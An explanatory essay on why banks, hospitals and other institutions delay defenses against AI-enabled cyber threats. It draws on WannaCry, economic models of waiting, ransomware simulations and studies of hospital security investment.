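# Why institutions delay defenses against AI-enabled threats until incidents accumulate

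## What it means to wait for incidents, and four explanations

Banks, hospitals, insurers, regulators and AI developers often adopt a safeguard against a digital attack only after the attack has done damage, even when someone had predicted it and the safeguard was already for sale. This pattern predates artificial intelligence, but AI makes it more harmful because attackers can launch familiar attacks more cheaply and repeat them faster.

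In July 2016 two official watchdogs, the National Data Guardian and the Care Quality Commission, warned Britain's Department of Health that cyber attacks could cut hospitals off from their patient records. In March and April 2017 NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told hospitals to install a software update, or patch, that closed a security flaw. On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread through that flaw and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. National health bodies wrote to every trust only after the attack, asking its board to make sure it had carried out all 39 alerts that NHS Digital had sent that spring. This chronology comes from *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending auditor.

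A **reactive defense** is a safeguard that an organization adopts after a threat has harmed it or its peers. An **early defense** is one that it adopts after a credible warning but before any such harm. A retailer that strengthens its logins the week after an attack shuts down a rival's checkouts is therefore reactive, even though it has lost nothing itself. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) argues formally that waiting can be worthwhile when no single attack is catastrophic, so a reactive defense is not necessarily a foolish one.

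Other people's incidents seem to move organizations at least as much as their own do. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and the bigger charities from year to year. In the summer of 2025, its interviewers asked 521 businesses what had helped improve their security over the past twelve months. Reports of incidents in general were named by 61%, incidents in the same sector by 51%, and direct experience of an incident by 41%. Respondents could name several influences, and the most common was outside experts, at 64%. The repeat interviews also linked incidents to improvement. Organizations that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve on all five controls of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, while those with a minor incident showed no clear change. The government's analysts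 call this "a generally reactive approach", though they also judge that businesses and charities lean towards the proactive overall.

It is less clear whether attacks lead organizations to spend more on security. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite IBM for the claim that lagging companies raise their security spending dramatically after a successful attack. But *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a systematic review of research on small and medium-sized firms, reports that no research had observed budgets rising substantially after an attack. Both could be true, since a small firm that has just lost a month's revenue has little left to spend. However, only two studies in the review had looked at how much firms invested, so the lack of evidence may be due to how few researchers had looked.

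### Four dates

Comparing cases requires four dates: the first credible warning, the day an organization could first buy or install a workable defense, the first serious loss, and wide adoption. Wide adoption means that most of the organizations exposed to the threat use the defense. The delay to be explained is the time between the defense becoming available and its wide adoption. Measuring from the warning would include time when organizations had no workable defense to adopt. Measuring from the loss would show only how fast they respond to harm, so a hospital that patched the morning after an attack would score almost perfectly even if the patch had been available for years. The date of the first loss is still useful for separating early adopters from reactive ones.

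Fixing these dates takes judgment, as WannaCry shows. The reviews of July 2016 are the best candidate for a first warning, although they concerned cyber attacks in general. The government had written to trusts in 2014 that they needed "robust plans" to leave old software such as Windows XP by April 2015, but most of the infected health-service machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and their users had not installed the patch. It is also unclear which defense to count. Microsoft released the patch about two months before the attack, but the National Audit Office found that proper management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected a trust whether or not it had patched. There were also losses before WannaCry, since one trust had cancelled 2,800 appointments after a ransomware attack in October 2016. Wide adoption has no recorded date, so the letter to the boards has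 to stand in for it. If only the patch counts, the delay was a little over two months, which is short for a large organization but still left time for the attack.

### The attacks, and what AI changes in them

Ransomware encrypts an organization's files so that the owner cannot open them, and the attackers then demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Offline backups limit the damage, and strong logins and prompt patching keep many attackers out. AI mainly reduces the human work an attack requires. Human crews have had to choose the target, break in, move through the network and decide what to take, and Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained criminals, not of weak targets, has limited the number of attacks. An AI agent can take over some of those steps and pick out the most valuable stolen files. Britain's National Cyber Security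 Centre (NCSC) said in January 2024 that it expected AI to increase the global ransomware threat within two years.

A phishing message imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to reveal a password or open a harmful file. The usual defense is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. But a fake website can also ask for the code and pass it on immediately. A phishing-resistant login prevents this by using a hardware security key or a passkey, which is cryptographically tied to the real website and will not work on an imitation. AI makes the imitation more convincing, and an attacker can now send thousands of messages, each written for its recipient in fluent prose.

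In business email compromise, a fraudster hijacks or imitates a company mailbox and asks a colleague or customer to send money or data to the wrong place, often by changing the bank details on a genuine invoice. No malware is needed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses to this fraud in 2025. In deepfake fraud, the request comes in synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person, such as a finance director on a call. Both frauds fail if the employee calls back on a number already on file, or if a second person must approve the payment. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports the FBI's view that AI lets criminals generate convincing synthetic content, including personalized conversations, at scale.

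Attackers who exploit unpatched software enter through a flaw that the vendor has fixed but the user has not. AI mainly speeds up this kind of attack. Anyone who compares the code before and after a patch can work out where the flaw was. Murphy and Stone describe a security researcher who had OpenAI's GPT-4 analyze the patches for a flaw in a software library and produce a working attack. One of the pair then exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public descriptions of the flaws and the history of the code. Both models are long outdated. Hospitals had about two months to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry, and an organization that takes that long today is exposed for most of that time.

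Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, including the October attacks, and said that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The defenses were therefore available, most of them for years, and the question is why so many organizations lacked them.

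### Four explanations for the delay

Bad management is the obvious suspect. After WannaCry the National Audit Office compared the infected trusts with the Care Quality Commission's ratings of their leadership and found no clear relationship. It makes sense, then, to ask what a competent manager would do. Suppose a safeguard costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by d. If the attack would cost everyone together L, and the share s of that loss falls on the firm, then a firm that looks only to its own accounts buys the safeguard when

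C < d × s × L.

The safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole whenever C < d × L. The four explanations concern different parts of this comparison.

The decision-maker may not bear the whole loss. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality, and here it makes s smaller than one. After the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of such events, put the loss at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that more than half of the loss fell on the carmaker and the rest on suppliers and downstream businesses. If the carmaker's share is assumed to be 55%, a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance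 of such an attack by one percentage point is worth £19 million a year to the country but only about £10.5 million to the firm, so the firm would decline it at a price of £15 million a year. Externalities are only a partial explanation, because a firm with a billion pounds of its own at stake still has ample reason to buy cheap protection, and much of what stops these attacks is cheap.

Insurance may delay defenses by absorbing firms' losses or by being slow to price the risk. A policy moves part of the firm's remaining share of the loss to the insurer, which reduces s further. That need not weaken security, because an insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to firms that use MFA or refusing to cover those that don't. But insurers set prices largely from past claims. While claims are few, they have little basis for requiring a particular safeguard, and by the time they require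 it, they have already paid for many attacks. In the UK government survey, the share of businesses whose insurers influenced their security decisions a fair amount or a great deal rose from 26% in 2021 to 43% in 2025. The rise is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show why insurers acted.

Regulation often follows harm. A law can require a safeguard outright or set a penalty that makes it worthwhile for the firm, so the timing depends on the regulatory trigger, the event or measurement that brings a rule into effect. The trigger can be a breach, a total of losses, a date or the result of a capability test. If it is a breach, someone has to be harmed before the rule applies. Before May 2017, the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether NHS trusts followed its security advice. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and none had passed, but it had no power to make them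 fix the problems. The department published its formal reply to the 2016 warnings in July 2017, a year after receiving them and two months after the WannaCry attack. Work was already under way before the attack, however, so the attack may have hastened a response that was coming anyway.

People may also judge the threat from a record that does not yet contain it. This concerns d, which nobody can observe. Managers usually estimate it from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a defined group over a defined period, and for a new attack that rate is close to zero. As Murphy and Stone put it, a year without a damaging attack justifies no increase in the next year's budget. They concede that this was a fair reading of the past, when most weak firms escaped notice because attackers were scarce. AI removes that scarcity, and last year's record cannot reflect the change. In *The best laid plans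 or lack thereof* (2021), teams ran the security of a simulated company. Most suffered a break-in at their plant, and many bought cameras in the next round. One team never did, and it failed to spot an intruder retrieving a device that recorded keystrokes. The resulting data breach bankrupted it.

Official records lag in the same way. The FBI's annual internet crime report first counted AI-related complaints separately in April 2026, more than two years after the NCSC's warning. PPC Land notes that analysts applied the label only when the victim had mentioned AI. By that count, AI accounted for about $30 million of losses from business email compromise, or 1% of the total. A manager who used the 1% as a base rate would be assuming that victims later realized AI had produced the convincing imitation that fooled them.

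Some institutions delay even after they decide to act. Years before its 2017 breach, the American credit bureau Equifax had an audit that listed eight deficiencies in how it patched software, and its competitor Experian had already suffered an attack of similar size. Equifax set deadlines for the repairs and missed them, which Murphy and Stone blame on organizational gridlock. The breach exposed the records of about 148 million Americans. Indecision can also cause delay. By August 2026 many large companies had new money for defense against AI-driven attacks and the backing of their boards, yet Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* describes security chiefs still debating which products to buy. A larger s or a better estimate of d would not have helped Equifax or these companies much.

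### Why late defenses are easier to see

A successful attack has a known date and financial loss, and often leads to an official inquiry. When a defense works in time, the year looks the same as one without attacks. Most well-documented cases are therefore ones in which defenses came late, and they are better evidence of how delay happens than of how common it is. Surveys only partly correct for this because, as the UK government acknowledges in its technical report, organizations can describe only the incidents they have detected. Its analysts treat the ability to respond and recover as unknown for organizations that reported no incidents.

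The trusts that escaped WannaCry show how hard it is to count early defenders. At least 80 of the 236 trusts suffered disruption, which leaves up to 156 that did not. Some had presumably installed the patch or closed the gap in their firewalls. Others were lucky that a security researcher activated a kill switch on the evening of 12 May. NHS England believes that infections clustered in the north, the Midlands and the east because the program reached those regions before then.

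## Models in which waiting pays, and how firms that waited fared

A hospital that left Microsoft's patch uninstalled in the spring of 2017 and still escaped WannaCry saved its staff the work and lost nothing, but only by luck. A firm can also delay on purpose, and since 2003 economists have built models in which a careful firm chooses to wait.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Postponing a purchase has value when the buyer cannot get the money back and expects to learn something in the meantime. Economists call this the option value of waiting and calculate it with real-options analysis, so named because the firm, like the holder of a financial option, may buy but doesn't have to.

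Take a defense that costs 100 (the numbers are invented). With probability 0.7 the threat is serious and the defense saves the firm 150 over its life. Otherwise it saves 20. Buying now is worth

0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 20 − 100 = 11,

so an ordinary cost-benefit test approves the purchase. Now let the firm wait one period. If the threat is serious, the firm suffers a first loss of 30 and then buys a defense that can save only the remaining 120. If the threat is mild, it never buys. Waiting is worth

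0.7 × (150 − 30 − 100) = 14.

The firm does better to wait, even though it expects to be hit. Waiting has a 30% chance of sparing it from paying 100 for a defense worth 20, an average gain of 24, and a 70% chance of costing it 30, an average loss of 21. If the first loss is 40 instead of 30, the average loss from waiting rises to 28, and the firm should buy now. Waiting and buying now are equally good when the first loss is about 34. If the first loss is above 50, a firm that waited would not buy even after the threat had proved serious, because the remaining savings would be smaller than the price.

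Waiting stops being worthwhile when the first loss is large or permanent. A bankrupt firm has no use for what it has learned, and a hospital cannot make stolen patient records secret again. There is also no reason to wait if the firm can recover what it spends on the defense. If the vendor refunded the full 100 once the threat turned out to be mild, buying now would be worth at least 35. Security software rented by the month comes fairly close to that.

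Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) develop this reasoning for the US Department of Homeland Security in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. They argue that the more uncertain the payoff, the more a firm gains by deferring, and they propose that firms share what they know about attacks. In the example above, a firm that learned from its peers how serious the threat was, before any attack reached it, would buy only when it needed to and would avoid the first loss, which is worth 35. But firms like to receive such information and are reluctant to give it.

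Gordon and his colleagues also give the example of Target, an American retailer that discovered a major breach in December 2013. Target then told investors it would "accelerate a previously planned investment of approximately $100 million" in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers, so it had evidently judged the purchase worthwhile before the breach and had not hurried. Case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and JPMorgan Chase led Gordon and his colleagues to conclude that firms raise security spending immediately and significantly after a major breach. All four are large companies with famous breaches, so this finding doesn't contradict the review that found no such rise among smaller firms. The case studies also suggest why owners might tolerate delay. Major breaches often reduced the year's earnings but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures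 such as the share price.

A firm may also wait because a better defense could become available. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2017), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, model a firm whose losses from attacks fluctuate at random while new patches arrive at unpredictable times. The option to invest is worth more when losses are more uncertain or a patch is more likely. They also note that the original wait-and-see argument holds only if the incident the firm waits for is not catastrophic. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* depends on the same condition.

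### The iterated weakest link

Unlike the firm in the worked example, which is unsure whether a single threat is serious, most firms face many threats and don't know which one attackers will use. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models that situation as a repeated game. The name comes from the idea that a system is only as secure as its weakest point, and that attackers move on to the next weakest once the defender has repaired the first.

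In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defense. The model ranks the threats by each attack's expected cost to the attacker, which starts at $15,000 and rises by $1,000 with each threat. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender knows the price of every defense but can only estimate the attacker's costs, so the fourth threat on the list may be cheaper to carry out than the third. The attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left open if it is profitable. The defender can block that one in the next round.

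Without uncertainty, the defender buys 11 defenses and never suffers an attack. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, this would explain the number, because the first 11 threats each cost between $15,000 and $25,000 to carry out and the twelfth costs more than it brings in. Böhme and Moore then raise the uncertainty and compare a defender who must choose every defense at the start with one who can add more after seeing attacks.

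| Uncertainty about attack costs | All defenses chosen at the start: number | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending | Reaction allowed: number bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0.0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
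| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At moderate uncertainty, the defender who must decide in advance buys 12 defenses, one more than before, as a margin for error. The defender who can react buys nine and suffers attacks two and a half times as often, but earns a much better return because the later money goes to weaknesses that attackers have used. At high uncertainty, the defender who must decide in advance doesn't know where to start, so they buy nothing and suffer an attack in every round. The defender who can react still starts with seven defenses.

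Unrecoverable up-front costs complicate this. Böhme and Moore find that at moderate uncertainty, these costs lead the defender who can react to buy more defenses at the start. This result looks odd because an unrecoverable price was the reason to wait in the worked example. A likely explanation is that this defender will end up paying for many of the defenses anyway, and a one-time purchase is worth more the earlier it is made.

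The game leaves out some of the ways waiting goes wrong. Each attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, so no single attack can ruin the defender. The defender also has a complete list of threats and sees each successful attack in time to respond by the next round. That last assumption is important. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organizations that invest in responding to incidents only after the number, severity or cost of incidents reaches a set level. Besides the problems caused by delay, the organizations fell into a loop that kept managers from seeing the risk, presumably because an organization with little capacity to detect incidents records few of them and so sees little reason to add capacity.

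The largest omission in Böhme and Moore's model is harm to others. They count only the defender's private costs and say public policy may still be needed to make up for the harm that low initial spending does to everyone else. They see their result as an addition to the usual explanation of weak security, since even a firm that bore every cost itself might sensibly start with too few defenses to stop all attacks.

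### When other people pay for the wait

The worked example can be extended to measure this harm. Write q for the chance that the threat is serious, f for the first loss, m for what the defense saves if the threat is mild, and C for its price. A firm that would buy once it knew the threat was serious should buy at once when

q × f > (1 − q) × (C − m).

The left side is the expected cost of waiting and the right side is the expected gain. Now suppose, as in the previous section, that only a share s of every loss falls on the firm. The full losses are then f/s and m/s, and for society as a whole the firm should buy at once when

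q × f/s > (1 − q) × (C − m/s).

With the original numbers, the firm compares 21 with 24 and waits. If it bears two-thirds of the losses, the comparison for society is 31.5 with 21, which favors defending now. The firm's choice differs from the best one for society once the firm's share, s, drops below 0.9, so a fairly small externality is enough to make a delay that is sensible for the firm a mistake for society. For a decision this close, the assumed 55% share for Jaguar Land Rover would be far below that threshold. Firms do not seem to correct for this, since the executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave externalities little or no weight in deciding what to spend.

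In that calculation, the harm passes directly from the firm to its customers and suppliers. Harm can also spread through the attackers, who spend one victim's ransom on attacking the next. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates this with 5,000 firms, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. In each round, every gang picks 100 firms at random, so each firm has a 64% chance of being a target, close to the rate organizations report in surveys.

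Firms start with an average 28% chance of stopping an attack, the share of ransomware attacks that victims in an industry survey stopped before the attackers encrypted any data. The simulation assumes that a firm gets this much protection by spending 1% of its resources a year, roughly the real average. Further spending adds less and less protection, and protection wears off unless the firm keeps spending. A firm that fails to stop an attack pays for recovery and a ransom that rises with the firm's size. Gangs must also spend money on each attack, about $1 for every $3 they earn, a ratio drawn from estimates of the Conti gang's accounts, so a poor gang cannot afford to attack a rich and well-defended firm.

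In every round, each firm calculates the expected cost of doing nothing, of investing the optimal amount and of buying insurance, then picks the cheapest option. Hastings and Sethumadhavan call this perfect play, though it is perfect only given what the firms know. The firms infer the chance of an attack from the share of firms that paid a ransom in the previous round, so their defense is reactive.

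In all 100 runs without any rules, the firms lost everything. Most chose neither security nor insurance in the early rounds, average protection fell almost to zero, and the gangs grew rich enough to attack every firm. Over a run, the gangs spent about $300 billion and collected about $17 trillion in ransoms.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every firm to spend a minimum share of its resources on security in each round. At 1%, average protection took some 600 rounds to climb above 70%. During that time the gangs lived off small and weak firms, and the stronger firms slowly spent their wealth on security. At 2%, protection passed 70% by about the tenth round, before the gangs had built up any money. The attacks stopped, and the firms kept a sizeable part of their wealth while spending less on security in total than under the 1% rule. Minimums of 3% to 5% also stopped the attacks but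 wasted money. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that security is a weakest-link game between firms as well as within them, since the carelessness of weak firms pays for the attacks on strong ones, an effect they hadn't built into the rules.

Insurance made almost no difference in the simulations. Compulsory policies left firms as badly off as before and made insurers about 10% richer. Policies sold without a profit margin attracted more buyers but changed little else. The buyers would otherwise have done nothing, so average protection stayed as low as before. The simulated insurers charge weak firms more but never require a particular safeguard for cover, which some real insurers did after 2020.

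The 2% figure deserves less confidence than the mechanism. Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not claim that the simulation is realistic, and they note that real firms have not lost all their wealth to gangs. In the main runs, wealth changes hands but nobody creates any. When they let firms' wealth grow by 1% or more in each round, the firms outgrew their losses even though protection fell to zero. They decline to draw strong conclusions from those runs, but the results imply that the case for the 2% rule depends on an economy that doesn't grow. The simulation also omits direct links between firms, such as a supplier that passes on an infection, and adding those would probably strengthen the case for a minimum. In the model, any two firms that keep spending the same share of their wealth on security end up equally well protected however they use the money, but the evidence from hospitals casts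 doubt on that.

### What happened to hospitals

American hospitals are a good place to test these models because the law requires them to disclose breaches and an industry database records which security products they use. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, used a hazard model, which estimates how soon an event such as a breach will occur. According to a Temple University course summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the data covered 2,386 healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009. Investment was classed as proactive if an organization made it before suffering any breach, and reactive if made in response to one.

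Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investment was associated with fewer failures, but reactive investment was not. When they measured investment in money, each additional unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower. For reactive investment, the difference was 0.2%, indistinguishable from zero. Proactive investments were also more cost-effective. Their association with fewer failures was stronger for whole states than for single organizations, which Kwon and Johnson interpret as a sign that one hospital's security protects others. If so, the share s is below one for hospitals as well.

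Where the law pushed organizations to invest, the 4% shrank to about 1%. This suggests that a hospital gains more from a defense it chose after studying its own weak points than from one chosen by someone else. It doesn't show that regulation made hospitals less safe, because the law on its own was associated with fewer failures. Johnson makes a similar argument in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, where he objects to the advice to observe attacks first and spend later. Organizations learn by looking for likely failures, he says, and a calculation that treats early spending as a blind bet leaves this out. In terms of the worked example, a firm can learn about the threat by preparing for it, without first losing 30.

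Böhme and Moore's game and Kwon and Johnson's hospital study compare different things, so the second does not show that the first is wrong. In the game, the same defender does better when it can react. Kwon and Johnson compare different hospitals, and the ones that invested reactively had all suffered a breach already, so they may have been easier or more attractive targets. Their definition of proactive also considers only a hospital's own breaches. A hospital that bought encryption because a neighboring hospital had lost records would count as proactive, although it too had waited for an incident.

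Better-run hospitals may also invest earlier. They would then have fewer breaches for many reasons, and their early spending would be a sign of good management. Kwon and Johnson control for size, teaching status and the amount of computer equipment, and they statistically correct for hospitals choosing when to invest. Such corrections work only to the extent that the data capture what drives that choice, and databases don't record how well a hospital is managed.

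In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) draw on sociological work about how organizations seek approval. They distinguish substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it acquires the practice mainly to look respectable. They compare symbolic adoption to putting an alarm company's sticker in the window of a house with no alarm. They followed more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013, and measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital used.

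Across all hospitals, more security technology was associated with more breaches. Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups. In one group, which they identify as symbolic adopters, breaches became steadily more likely over time as security technology increased. In the other, the substantive adopters, the chance of a breach rose for about a year and then stayed roughly flat. When they tested investments made in earlier years, these helped only the substantive group. Hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group if they were small, old, for-profit, religious or part of a small hospital chain, and less likely if they trained doctors.

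The study's weak point is how it formed the groups. Angst and colleagues used a model to sort hospitals by the course of their breaches over the nine years, then interpreted the groups from the hospitals' other characteristics, without visiting any hospital to see whether staff used the security tools. The higher number of breaches in the symbolic group is therefore unsurprising. The hospitals' characteristics are more informative, and they mostly fit what the theory predicted, though the result for teaching hospitals was the opposite. The results could also reflect differences in detection. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations discover only one breach in ten, and those with more security tools may discover more.

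Other studies agree that buying a defense does not guarantee protection. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, examined data from 243 hospitals and found that regulatory compliance had no effect on security among those with mature security operations. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed companies over eight years and reports that security spending may not prevent breaches unless awareness of threats rises with it. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Organizations Struggling to Shift from Reactive to Proactive Cybersecurity* reports that a 2025 benchmarking study found American healthcare organizations' cybersecurity was still mainly reactive.

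The early investors fared better, but a badly run hospital would not necessarily have gained much by making the same purchase a year sooner. Management may not explain everything either, since the National Audit Office found that leadership ratings did not predict WannaCry infections. Early spending seems to help where somebody has thought about what it is for.

### When attacks become cheaper and faster

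In the worked example, AI raises both the chance that the threat is serious and the size of the first loss. If the chance rises from 0.7 to 0.8, buying now is worth 24 and waiting is worth 16. Waiting loses its advantage at about 0.73. The first loss grows because it includes all the damage attackers can do before the firm has chosen, bought and installed its defense. Murphy and Stone give an example of working attacks built within hours of a flaw becoming public. Firms still take as long as before to buy a defense.

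In Böhme and Moore's game, cheaper attacks make more threats profitable. If AI cut the cost of every attack by $5,000, a defender who knew all the costs would need 16 defenses instead of 11 to make every attack unprofitable. Faster attacks also undermine the assumption that the defender can respond after each one. If attackers get through three weak points in the time it takes to repair one, the defender loses $75,000 in that time instead of $25,000.

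The shortage of trained criminals that Murphy and Stone describe corresponds to a limit in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation, which has 50 gangs with 100 attempts each. Doubling the attempts raises a firm's chance of being a target from 64% to 87%, but losses rise less than proportionally because gangs begin to compete for the same victims. The cost of an attack may matter more. Under the simulation's formula, attacks stop being profitable once firms can block about 54% of attempts. If the cost halves, firms must block 70%, which is roughly the protection that Hastings and Sethumadhavan's 2% minimum buys. Any further fall in cost could make attacks profitable again, and gangs would need less money to launch them, so the safe minimum would have to rise.

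Uncertainty, by contrast, can justify waiting. Nobody knows yet which of the new AI-based security products will last, so by the logic of real options, firms have a good reason to delay buying one, as many of the security chiefs in the Axios report were doing in August 2026. Waiting may show a firm which cloned-voice detectors work, for example. But uncertainty is a poor reason to delay older defenses, such as using MFA and patching promptly. The NCSC judges that established good practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, so a firm that delays these defenses learns little about their value and remains exposed to attack.

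## Judging a threat that has little or no record

The calculation for waiting assumes a known chance, such as 70%, that a threat is serious. Managers have to estimate that chance, and the base rate is the sensible place to start. If 20 of 1,000 similar firms suffered a certain attack last year, 2% is a better first guess for next year than most managers could reach by studying their own network, because it already includes the effect of causes that nobody thought to list. Starting with the base rate also makes managers less likely to be swayed by a vivid story. Insurers use base rates to price house fires, which works because many houses burn every year for much the same reasons. But a new kind of attack has produced few events to count, and its causes may be changing.

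### What a quiet record can show

A firm with a 5% yearly risk of a serious attack has a 77% chance of getting through five years without one (0.95 to the fifth power). A firm with a 1% risk has a 95% chance. Five years without an attack are therefore weak evidence of which risk a firm faces. A manager who initially thought the two equally likely should, after those five years, be only 55% confident that the firm's risk is 1%.

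Pooling the records of many firms helps. If the yearly rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no incidents in 1,000 firm-years (for example, 1,000 firms observed for one year) would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. Seeing none in that many firm-years therefore puts the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which would justify spending very little on the threat.

That conclusion holds only if the firm-years are independent of one another. Ten years of records from 100 hospitals add up to 1,000 firm-years, but WannaCry disrupted at least 80 English trusts in a single outbreak. For an event that strikes many hospitals at once, the record is closer to ten observations than to 1,000, and ten years without one are compatible with a yearly rate as high as 26%.

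The conclusion also assumes a constant rate, which AI makes doubtful. Suppose the rate is 0.1% a year today and doubles every four months. In two years it would reach 6.4%, more than 20 times the ceiling that the clean record seemed to set. If it had been rising at the same pace before today, 1,000 firms would together have had an expected 0.4 incidents over the past year, and most likely none. They could expect about three in the coming year and 27 in the year after that. A firm that waited for a convincing number of incidents would see them in the second year, with little time left to install defenses.

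The doubling time is invented, and growth like this always ends. Another two years at the same pace would give every firm four successful attacks a year. Assuming steady growth can be as wrong as assuming a constant rate. The example supports only the point that one would expect a clean record shortly before a steep rise.

### Rare events and near misses

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to treat rare events as rarer than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half had to learn them by pressing two buttons, each of which drew an outcome at random. They could press as often as they liked before choosing for real money.

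One of the six problems resembles buying a safeguard. The students could lose 3 points for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

Much of the gap came from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, and 78% of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its true odds would predict. In the problem with the certain loss, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also counted for more, as the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%.

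The experiment was small, with 25 students facing each problem in each group and points worth two cents, and its rarest event had a 2.5% chance. Researchers also dispute what it measured. Fox and Hadar suggested that the students had simply seen too few rare events, not undervalued them. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that the effect goes beyond such sampling error. If small samples are the whole problem, publishing good incident statistics should fix it, but statistics alone won't be enough if people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen.

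*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, a Wharton School working paper, describes protection as a choice between a sure cost and a chance of a much larger loss, and notes that companies as well as individuals often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes. Part of the reason may be that they consider the risk one year at a time. A 5% yearly risk becomes a 40% risk over ten years, which is roughly how long some hospital software stays in use.

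Near misses do supply experience, but it can mislead. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that organizations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because managers count these as successes. In one of their experiments, all participants received the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so any difference in their decisions would come from the near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, apply the idea to people underprepared for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. As the title indicates, a near miss can also make people more careful.

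Hospital trusts that escaped WannaCry because a researcher found its kill switch in time had a near miss. How a manager records a near miss changes the estimated risk a good deal. Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network once a year, and one such intrusion in ten would end in disaster. After five years, the company has a 59% chance of having had no disaster. If it has had none, a manager who counts only disasters would estimate the annual risk at zero, while one who counts intrusions would get close to the true 10%.

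### What floods do to insurance

American flood insurance shows how long the effect of an actual disaster lasts. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy it, and the federal government sets the price, which barely changes after a flood. Detailed maps and decades of records describe the risk. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) combined data on every policy in the country with records of 643 floods large enough for a presidential disaster declaration. Because the timing of a flood is close to random, he could compare communities that had just flooded with those that hadn't.

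The number of insured homeowners in a flooded community rose by as much as 9%, then declined steadily until the effect was indistinguishable from zero after nine years. Insurance purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. This happened whether or not the two communities had similar flood histories, and distance from the flood within a television market made no difference.

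One more flood barely changes a risk estimate based on decades of records. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the full 50-year record, their risk estimates did not follow the jump and later decline in flood insurance purchases. That pattern could arise because people forget past floods, or because newcomers know only about the years since they arrived. Gallagher can't fully separate these explanations because his data don't show who dropped a policy, but purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations. Staff turnover could have the same effect in a company if the people who lived through an attack leave and their successors see only the cost of the defenses.

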